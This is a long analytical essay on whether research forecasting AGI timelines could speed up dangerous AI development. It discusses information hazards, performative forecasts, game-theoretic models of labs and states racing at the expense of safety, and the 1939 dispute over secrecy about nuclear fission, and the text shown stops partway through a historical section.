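# Can research on AI timelines speed up dangerous AI?

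## What timelines research studies and how it could speed up AI

Timelines research estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach specified levels of ability, and the reasons for that timing. The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in much of this literature means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets, extend past trends and build mathematical models. They hope the results will help governments plan and help AI safety researchers decide which problems to work on first.

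Timelines research may also do harm. To estimate when AI will reach some level, a forecaster usually has to study what makes AI improve, and an accurate account of that is also useful to anyone who wants it to improve faster. If developers, or the investors and governments behind them, learn from forecasters which efforts would speed up progress most, the dangers that forecasters wanted people to prepare for could arrive sooner.

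Forecasters have known about this worry for some years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts which questions the field should address first. Fifteen experts proposed questions and methods, and twelve then scored the pooled list from 1 to 5. One question was which information hazards (risks of harm from spreading true information) AI forecasts carry, and how forecasters should guard or share their data. It averaged 4.17 for importance, compared with 3.83 across all questions, and ranked in the top ten. Only ten people scored it, and they were rating how much the question matters, not how much harm forecasts could do. The agenda's proposals on dissemination cover scenario planning and ways to communicate probabilities, but none of them would measure the hazard.

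### Dates and drivers

The simplest forecast is a date with a probability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the text, and humans checked it.) They cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the median date was 2060. When the 2023 question was about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two events sound nearly the same.

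So a date alone is unreliable, and someone who reads "2047" learns roughly how soon to worry but nothing about what to build.

Other forecasters begin with the drivers of AI progress, the inputs that make AI systems more capable. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Algorithms are the methods a system uses to learn and work, and algorithmic progress is any improvement in them that lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. Data are the examples a system learns from. Money and skilled people are drivers too, because developers need money to pay for computers and people to come up with ideas.

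The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's, from 2020. Cotra used estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to gauge how much compute a comparable machine might need, then projected when developers would have that much. The median estimate was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift such a date by decades, and that updates with faster growth in compute and algorithms have since moved it much earlier. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI systems take over part of AI research and speed it up.

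A third group mostly extends trends. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the compute behind leading models. Sarma and colleagues report that this compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Some forecasters use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and compute. Others follow benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to measure and compare systems. The research group METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. At a 50 percent success rate, that length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

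An invented example shows how two of the drivers combine. Suppose that each year developers use four times as much compute and better algorithms double what each unit of compute achieves. "Effective compute" then grows eightfold a year (4 × 2). If a worrying ability needs 4,096 times today's effective compute, developers reach it in four years, because 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096. Without algorithmic progress, they would need six years. If better algorithms quadrupled what each unit achieves every year instead of doubling it, effective compute would grow sixteenfold a year and developers would need three years.

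In general, if compute grows by a factor *c* a year, algorithms by a factor *a*, and the ability needs *R* times today's effective compute, the wait in years is

T = log *R* / (log *c* + log *a*).

A forecaster needs *c* and *a* to work out T. But anybody who has the two numbers separately can also see which driver contributes more (compute, in this example, by two to one) and how much T would change if either increased. The same information could therefore help someone speed up AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' experts listed compute, talent, investment, economic impact and benchmark performance as candidate indicators of progress. A company can increase the first three by spending money. An indicator can predict progress without causing it, so a good forecast doesn't necessarily show what to spend money on, but it comes closer to doing so the better forecasters understand *why* an indicator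 works.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case against timelines research looks like this:

1. Timelines researchers find something true about what drives AI progress.
2. People who can act on it learn it from the research.
3. Those people then act differently.
4. Their actions bring dangerous AI sooner, or make it riskier when it comes.
5. Safety work does not gain as much from the same research.

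The conclusion, that the research does harm on balance, needs all five. Each is plausible for some piece of research, and each can fail.

The second premise looks weakest for the leading developers. Sarma and colleagues note that the most informative data on how much AI is speeding up AI research (productivity figures, logs, records of the research process) are proprietary to the companies. A developer with its own training records probably learns little about its methods from outsiders who lack those records. But for an investor, a minister or a smaller developer, a public forecast may well be the best account available.

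As for the third premise, people often read forecasts and don't act on them. Sarma and colleagues say that decision makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because a probability does not show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the expected date would change under, for example, a different level of investment or a different diplomatic strategy. This is sensible advice for a government, but it would also make forecasts more useful to someone who wants the date to come sooner.

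The second half of the fourth premise does not require AI to arrive any sooner. In a race, where each developer gains by being first and is tempted to give up safety for speed, a forecast could lead developers to cut a few months of testing even if it didn't change when AI arrived. The fifth premise compares the harms of publishing timelines with the benefits. Shared timelines can help people coordinate safety research and regulation, so one publication may both raise and lower risk, and forecasters disagree about which effect is larger.

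### Five channels

"Timelines research speeds up AI" could describe several quite different events, and they would leave different traces.

| Channel | How it would work | What evidence would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A developer learns from the research what to build or which approach to scale up. | Internal documents or testimony that tie a technical decision to the research, with a matching change in what the developer trained next |
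| Money | Investors or executives spend more, or sooner, because the research makes the payoff look nearer. | Budgets and investment memos that rely on the forecast, and a rise in spending beyond existing plans |
| Rivalry | A developer or government hurries for fear that somebody else will get there first. | Strategy papers or speeches that give a rival's expected progress as the reason, followed by shorter testing or an earlier release |
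| Measurement | Forecasters publish a score to track progress, and developers make the score their target. | Training aimed at the benchmark, with gains that carry over to tasks outside it |
| People | Forecasters take their skills to AI developers, or a forecast draws newcomers into building AI. | Job histories, and a record of what those people worked on afterwards |

Money and rivalry are hard to tell apart from outside because both lead to larger budgets. Sarma and colleagues argue that a big technology firm may spend heavily because it has concluded that AGI is near, or because it fears coming second if a competitor turns out to be right. They also argue that firms' forecasts and spending reinforce each other, since the firms that invest most are often the ones that announce the earliest dates. An outside forecaster who is blamed for a surge of investment may have had very little to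 do with it.

A benchmark that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what its designers wanted, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Sarma and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge. Researchers hid an answer option, and the model guessed the missing text correctly 57 percent of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. Score gains from seeing the questions in advance make forecasts less accurate and don't bring advanced AI closer. The measurement channel speeds up AI only when training for the benchmark builds a real ability, which is why the condition about tasks outside the benchmark is needed.

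Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts drive funding and attract talent, which may accelerate development, and that pessimistic forecasts may slow it. Their example is Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that became a plan for the chip industry. This is a good reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it doesn't show how strong the effect has been in AI.

### Information hazards

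The general idea behind the worry is called an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The agent need not be an enemy. Bostrom's category of development hazards includes progress in a field of knowledge that leads to new technological or economic capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. His example is the physicists who did basic research before the Second World War, most of whom had no weapon in mind.

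Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by the kind of information shared, and three of his types matter here. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to get others working on it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to an idea that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and a hint about where to look shortens the search.

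An AI developer usually means no harm but faces a similar search through thousands of published methods. A forecaster who gathers scattered papers and shows that one line of work accounts for most of the recent progress may tell a developer where to look, even without revealing anything new. The fact that the information was already public is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds.

Secrecy also has risks. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people who notice them may infer that the idea is valuable.

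One of his military examples resembles the rivalry channel. Suppose a country leads in weapons, but its secrets leak, so it can't stay more than about one generation ahead of its rivals. If it develops new generations faster, its lead stays the same and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. The fourth premise can therefore hold even when nobody gains an advantage by hurrying.

The definition covers only true information, but a false forecast can also start a race. A minister who reads that a rival country is three years from AGI might double the budget even if the forecast is wrong. A forecast can increase funding and rivalry as long as people believe it. The method channel does require a finding that is at least roughly right, because developers gain nothing from a mistaken account of what works. The first premise is in that sense stricter than it has to be, and a full account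 would include the harm from inaccurate forecasts as well as accurate ones.

Bostrom catalogues harms but says he does not try to establish how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He allows that efforts to think about some area of risk, including existential risk, might do more harm than good, though he expresses the hope ("one likes to believe") that they reduce the risk on balance. Calling a forecast an information hazard means that it could do harm in a certain way, but doesn't settle whether to publish it.

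### A date or a path

In 2021, people concerned about AI risk debated publicly whether forecasters should keep quiet for such reasons. The debate began when a writer complained of having been discouraged from publishing a planned post about when AI would arrive, on the grounds that honest public discussion of timelines would make AI arrive sooner. Some participants found this hard to believe. Others thought the effect was real but small, and that public discussion was probably still worthwhile.

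The most useful contribution was to distinguish the claim that timelines are short from the claim that they are short because a particular line of research leads to AGI. The first claim is close to harmless when an ordinary writer makes it. The second is riskier if the path is obscure, or if it is well known but widely doubted and the text offers new evidence or good new arguments for it. In Bostrom's terms, revealing an obscure path is an idea hazard, while supporting a doubted one is closer to an attention hazard, though it also adds new evidence or arguments.

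Outside those two cases, the distinction gives forecasters a lot of freedom. By 2021, OpenAI had released GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that had improved greatly with size, and had explained at length why it expected larger ones to be better still. If that hadn't persuaded the head of an AI company, another forum post was very unlikely to. The counterargument was that most AI companies had not yet taken the benefits of larger models seriously, so many people could still be persuaded, and some of them read the forum.

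The effect of a forecast also depends on who makes it. If a famous AI scientist or a politician announced in a prominent article that a focused project could build AGI today, this might help set off an international race, even if the article didn't explain how to build it. Distinguishing between when AGI could arrive and how to build it therefore mainly helps in judging whether timelines research speeds up AI by revealing methods. The distinction helps much less in judging effects on investment and rivalry, because a date alone can increase both if the right people believe it.

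This also leaves forecasters with a difficult trade-off, because the reasons that let other people check a date are the risky part to share. If forecasters don't describe the path they expect AI to take, readers have to take the date on trust. Forecasters who think the path is too dangerous to describe may leave out the date too, and then the public hears mostly from people who have fewer scruples or something to sell.

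### What would have happened anyway

Acceleration here means how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without a given piece of work. Nobody can observe when it would have arrived otherwise, and it is easy to mistakenly compare progress before and after the work instead.

One participant in the 2021 argument gave the modest example of an idea they had in about 2014. A song converted into a picture of its frequencies is basically an image, so programs built to restyle images might also work on music. The first similar paper the participant knew of appeared in 2018. Posting the idea in 2014 might have sped up this work by up to four years, or not at all, since the idea may have been poor, readers may have ignored it, or the companies with large music libraries may have had business reasons not to pursue it.

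The earlier invented example shows the size of the error. Forecasters publish a finding and developers adopt it at once, so algorithms quadruple the yield of compute each year instead of doubling it. The dangerous ability, which requires twelve doublings of effective compute, arrives after three years instead of the four that the old trend implied. If developers would have found the same improvement themselves six months later, however, the forecasters did not speed things up by a whole year. Without the publication, developers would have made one and a half doublings in the first half-year, at the old pace of three a year, and the other ten and a half at the new pace of four a year. That would have taken three years and a month and a half, so the forecasters brought the ability forward by a month and a half. If the finding had been a one-off gain that did not affect the pace of later work,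 and developers would have found it anyway before the ability arrived, publishing it would not have brought the ability forward at all.

Even if the research does speed up AI, the speed-up may not last. If it led developers to make some easy improvements early, they can't make those improvements later, and progress slows back towards its old path. The give-back is the part of the early speed-up that is lost in this way.

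The most useful evidence is about what would have happened without the research, such as whether other groups were already close to the same result, whether a developer's plans predate the publication, and whether developers who never saw the research moved at the same time as those who did. The more obvious the path, the sooner someone else would have found it, and the less a forecaster can have added by describing it. The same test applies to the fifth premise. If a safety team would have started the same project anyway because of what it saw AI systems doing, the project doesn't count as a benefit of the forecast.

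## Formal models of forecasts, investment and races

Money is the easiest of these channels to put into a formula. An investor values a dollar that arrives later below a dollar today, because today's dollar could earn a return in the meantime. If that return is *r* a year, a payoff of *V* that arrives in *T* years is now worth

*V* / (1 + *r*)ᵀ.

In an invented example, AGI will earn its developer $1 trillion, and the developer's investors want a return of 10 percent a year. If they expect AGI in 20 years, the payoff is worth about $149 billion today ($1 trillion divided by 1.1²⁰). If a credible forecast persuades them that AGI is only 10 years away, the same payoff is worth about $386 billion, and the developer can justify spending up to 2.6 times as much to get it. The incentive to hurry grows in the same proportion, because collecting the trillion one year earlier is worth an extra $15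 billion today if AGI is 20 years away and $39 billion if AGI is 10 years away.

The shorter forecast matters more to investors who want a higher return. At 3 percent a year, it raises the present value by a third, from $554 billion to $744 billion. At 20 percent, it raises the value sixfold, from $26 billion to $162 billion, so a venture fund should care about timelines much more than a government that borrows cheaply.

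The effect also depends on what investors believed before the forecast. If they already gave even odds to 10 and 20 years, they would value the payoff at $267 billion, again using a 10 percent discount rate. A forecast that moved them to 80 percent on the nearer date would raise this by 27 percent, to $338 billion. Most real forecasts shift probabilities in roughly this way, so the jump from $149 billion to $386 billion is an extreme case.

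### A forecast that changes its own date

If the extra money brings AI sooner, publishing the forecast makes it wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would defeat itself because people would act on it and so change the economy. A forecast that influences what it predicts is now usually called "performative".

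In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, replied that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction in advance. If the outcome lies within fixed limits and depends continuously on the forecast (a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump), at least one forecast will come true after publication.

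A second invented example applies this to AI. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 2040 if nobody published a forecast, and the public expects it in 2050. Suppose also that each year by which a published forecast undercuts the public's expectation brings the true date forward by 0.1 year. If forecasters publish the date *F*, then

true date = 2040 − 0.1 × (2050 − *F*).

A forecaster who publishes 2040 undercuts the public by ten years, and AI arrives in 2039. If the forecaster publishes 2039 instead, AI arrives in 2038.9. To find the forecast that comes true, set the true date equal to *F*:

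*F* = 2040 − 0.1 × (2050 − *F*)

0.9 *F* = 2040 − 205 = 1835

*F* ≈ 2038.9

Publication has brought AI forward by about 1.1 years. More generally, if *s* is the sensitivity (0.1 here) and *G* is the gap between the public's expectation and the date without publication (10 years here), the acceleration is

*s* × *G* / (1 − *s*).

Everything depends on *s*, and no amount of algebra will reveal what it is.

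| Sensitivity *s* | Forecast that comes true | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2039.9 | AI arrives about five weeks sooner |
| 0.1 | 2038.9 | about 1.1 years sooner |
| 0.3 | 2035.7 | about 4.3 years sooner |
| 0.5 | 2030 | 10 years sooner |
| −0.1 | 2040.9 | about 11 months later |

The last row covers the case where governments respond to a short forecast mainly by slowing developers down. The sensitivity also depends on how much people trust the forecast. If they move their own expectations only a fifth of the way towards it, a sensitivity of 0.1 falls to 0.02 and the acceleration to less than three months.

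The effect also depends on the gap between the forecast and what the public already expects. If the public already expected AI in 2040, publishing a forecast of 2040 would change nothing, and if it expected AI in 2030, the forecast would calm people down and delay AI slightly. All of these figures compare publishing the forecast with it never being published. They shrink if somebody else would have corrected the public's expectation anyway, or if part of the early gain in progress is later lost.

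In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning, where a deployed model can change the data used to train the next one. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use. Developers who keep retraining will settle on a stable model if, among other conditions, the model doesn't change the data too much. For a single number scored by its squared error, the limit is a sensitivity of 1, which means that the outcome shifts by as much as the forecast does. With a sensitivity of 0.1, each revision of the AI forecast leaves a tenth of the previous error, so an error of a year shrinks to about five weeks and then to a few days. Above 1, each revision would make the error larger.

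The real response to a forecast may not follow a straight line. Suppose that any forecast of 2035 or earlier frightens a government into a crash programme that produces AI in 2034, while later forecasts have no effect and AI arrives in 2040. Forecasts of 2034 and 2040 are then both self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate if it is made, and a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the safer one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) includes a model of a prediction market whose forecasts end up close to a self-consistent value if each trader has little weight. The paper also covers procedures in which the starting point helps determine which of several such values the forecasts reach. A market on AI dates could in principle settle on 2034 because its first traders were alarmed.

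### When rivals know their own strength

The standard model of how rivals trade safety for speed comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016.

In one model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

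A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. *μ* determines how much skill matters. If *μ* is small, the teams have similar capabilities and one can easily get ahead by skimping on safety.

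Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

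*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity or more teams mean less safety.

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins and chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, also capped at 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second-place team. A strong team therefore also takes big risks when a rival is close behind.

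For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity *e* and maximum capability *μ* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor each other's. A team that doesn't know its own strength might give up safety in a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has much less to lose by cutting corners, because it would rarely win otherwise. Once teams know their own strength, whether it is safer for them to know each other's too depends on how hostile they are and how much skill matters.

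Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI developers know what resources they have, but not how hard AI is to build or which routes are most likely to lead there, so in effect they don't know how capable they are. This is the closest link between the model and timelines research, because forecasters try to find out those two things. If forecasters show that compute drives most of the progress, a developer with many chips learns that it is strong. Its rivals can often estimate how many chips it has, so they learn this too.

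Today's leading developers, though, have probably learned much about their own strength from their training records. Outside research can add less to that than to their knowledge of how they compare with others. In the model, knowing more about how they compare can make a disaster either more or less likely.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop this assumption and find that openness between rivals is often safer than the earlier model suggests.

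They keep most of the earlier set-up, with two states that each subtract safety from capability to get a performance level *k*. But the state with the higher *k* wins only with some probability:

Pr(state 1 wins) = e^(*mk₁*) / (e^(*mk₁*) + e^(*mk₂*)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues call *m* the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 10 and 99 percent when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which luck does not affect who wins.

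Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because a state has little reason to skimp on safety if doing so hardly improves its chance of winning. States that know nothing about capability, even their own, are never in more danger than states that know only their own, so complete ignorance is still an advantage.

Telling the two states about each other can make the race safer or more dangerous. If they learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the weaker one sees that it would lose even if it cut corners and the stronger one can be careful and still win. If they learn that they are close, both have a strong reason to sacrifice safety.

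In a very decisive race, the second effect can dominate. Openness is then dangerous whenever the two states happen to be close in capability, while secrecy is dangerous only when the winner is weak. In a race without luck, the winner is weak only if both states are. When capabilities vary widely, this is less common than the two states being close.

As luck becomes more important, close rivals who know they are close quickly become more careful, because a small sacrifice of safety no longer gains them much. A state that knows only its own weakness changes its behaviour more slowly. In one set of simulations (*μ* = 1.44, enmity 0.9), openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The exact threshold is of little use outside those settings, since nobody can measure *m* in a real race.

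Experimental evidence gives some reason to doubt that people who are losing a race give up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on what their opponent did, their position in the race and how the first round had gone. But the race was short and simple, and the central findings came from exploratory rather than preregistered analyses. The theory's prediction that laggards give up therefore needs further testing, but the result is not yet enough to reject it.

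### Distance and route

Both models fit timelines research badly in one respect, because they describe what rivals know about each other's strength, whereas a forecaster mostly reveals how far away the goal is and how to get there. Neither model includes the time it takes to develop AGI. Teams have their capabilities from the start, one of them wins, and the only question is how safely. A forecast that moves AGI from 20 years away to 10 has no obvious place in either model, because it gives every team the information that AGI is closer but not who is ahead.

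News about the route to advanced AI fits the model somewhat better. It shows developers how strong they are, and it may also change how decisive they think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this decisiveness, *m*, to be low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when it is clear how to turn resources into success. A forecaster who shows that progress follows predictably from compute gives readers reason to think *m* is high, and in the model that belief leads states to take more risks.

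Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that expect rapid progress probably also think a race is decisive, so even a forecast that gives only a date has some influence. They warn policymakers that hype about fast, certain progress could raise the danger needlessly. Their example was the excitement about language models, at a time when they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example is less convincing now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen swiftly, and that many people now expect it within a decade. But the warning also applies to accurate forecasts, because in the model, believing that a race is decisive makes states careless.

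Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states know *m* and agree on it. But they note that a state might cut corners because it thinks its *rival* believes the race is decisive, even if the state itself has doubts. A famous public forecast can easily create such a belief, because each government knows that the other has read it.

### Does a nearer date make rivals race?

Some newer models do include time. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model uses the present value of the benefit of being first, so a shorter forecast makes this benefit larger, as in the trillion-dollar example. The main result is that countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit exceeds the perceived risks, and cooperation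 is more stable when it does not.

But a shorter forecast brings the dangers closer too. At a 10 percent discount rate, moving AGI from 20 years away to 10 multiplies the present value of the prize by 2.6, and the discounted harm from any disaster that would come with it by the same factor. A country that thought the risk wasn't worth taking should still think so. The date matters when a country compares AGI with things that happen at other times, such as paying for data centres now. It should therefore affect a country's spending more than its caution.

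Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that impatience explains little of why labs hurry. Gan models three labs during the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that racing labs take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, using figures from another group's worked example. If the labs instead chose one common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. All of these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates.

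Gan adds a breakdown of the reasons for speed. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers its measure of accumulated danger by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of these, 0.25 come from wanting the money sooner, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates for all three, and 7.5 from the contest for a commercial prize. Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At 10 percent, the first two parts would total about 2.5 points, and the contest would still account for most of the hurry. However, the split partly follows from Gan's method, which sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at the assumed speed.

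If Gan is roughly right, a forecast does more harm by making a lab worry about losing its lead than by making it expect the payoff sooner.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. In the model, greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither state can be sure that racing would succeed. Reducing that uncertainty makes the leading state more confident and the trailing state more desperate, so both are more inclined to race.

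This is probably the result that bears most directly on timelines research. It implies that forecasters could encourage a race by narrowing the range of plausible dates, even if the middle of the range stayed the same. In the same model, pausing is in states' own interest if they believe that losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough, so a forecast that includes a convincing account of the danger might push them towards caution. But the variable covers both doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and doubt about whether the leading state will win, and a real forecast could settle one without settling the other.

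All of this assumes that racing is sometimes in a state's interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the usual case for racing and reject it. The case begins with the claim that AGI is feasible soon, for which timelines research can supply evidence. It also requires three other claims: that AGI would give whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everybody else, that national security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or will race. A forecast of short timelines alone doesn't establish any of these. Rendall and colleagues dispute the last one, at least for now, because they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing.

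In the version of the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) counter that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race itself is extremely dangerous. Suppose we lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 to reflect that danger. Each state now prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, and races only if it expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. A forecast can still cause harm here, but mainly by convincing each government that the other is about to race.

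*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In that model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when each side moves, so the fear of coming second dominates. The disagreement is largely about whether a country can make itself safer by holding back. If it expects the same catastrophe whoever wins the race, it gains nothing from restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, restraint helps because the danger depends on how careful the winner was. Root (2026) is also more hopeful in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finding that risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

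### Openness in a race that takes time

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards. When rivals can watch and respond, information about each other's strength may make everyone safer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the firms get too far ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or pace themselves, and when the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

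Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Forecasters who track what each developer can do therefore help sustain pacing, since their measurements help rivals check on each other. This argument does not justify publishing a better route to AGI, which would help a firm that wants to cheat as much as one that wants to monitor its rival.

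Gan also considers labs that publish all their capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears and the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. A forecaster's paper is a long way from the ideal case because it reveals none of the labs' private research, though it might help a little by explaining to everyone at once what drives progress.

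Better monitoring doesn't always help either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, assumes that a firm that stops development can never restart. If each firm takes too long to notice that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fast enough detection removes these equilibria. But when each firm has only moderate trust that the other is rational, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

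## Earlier technologies: atomic fission, missiles and Moore's law

Evidence of how strongly people react to a forecast has to come from cases in which they reacted, because algebra can't show it. The best documented case is probably nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei.

A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result is a chain reaction, which a reactor keeps steady and a bomb lets grow uncontrolled. Physicists learned of fission around the start of 1939 and next had to find out how many neutrons each split released. A number well above one would make nuclear power, and perhaps a bomb, look feasible.

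### Szilard's pact

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had feared such a weapon for years, wanted to keep that number from Germany. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) pieces together what happened from letters and interviews. In February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

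Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing, that fission releases neutrons. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March, Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who was first, but journals would delay printing them. Until then, manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

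Joliot refused. The French doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and feared losing credit and funding if others published first. They also thought the news was already out, partly because an American press release had wrongly described their result as confirming an earlier one from Washington. Like Fermi, they believed a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

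The timing supports Weart. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, dates Harteck's warning to April 1939, the month the estimate appeared. Physicists first learned from the finding that a route was open (the method channel), then told their governments what an enemy might do with it (the rivalry channel). The time a pact would have gained is harder to judge, but months seem more likely than years, and Germany never came close to a bomb anyway. Only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment, so secrecy might have lasted for some months. But German chemists had themselves discovered fission, and war broke out in September.

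### The withheld graphite measurement

A year later, Szilard had more success. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were carbon, in the form of graphite, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had settled the earlier dispute at Columbia, took Szilard's side this time.

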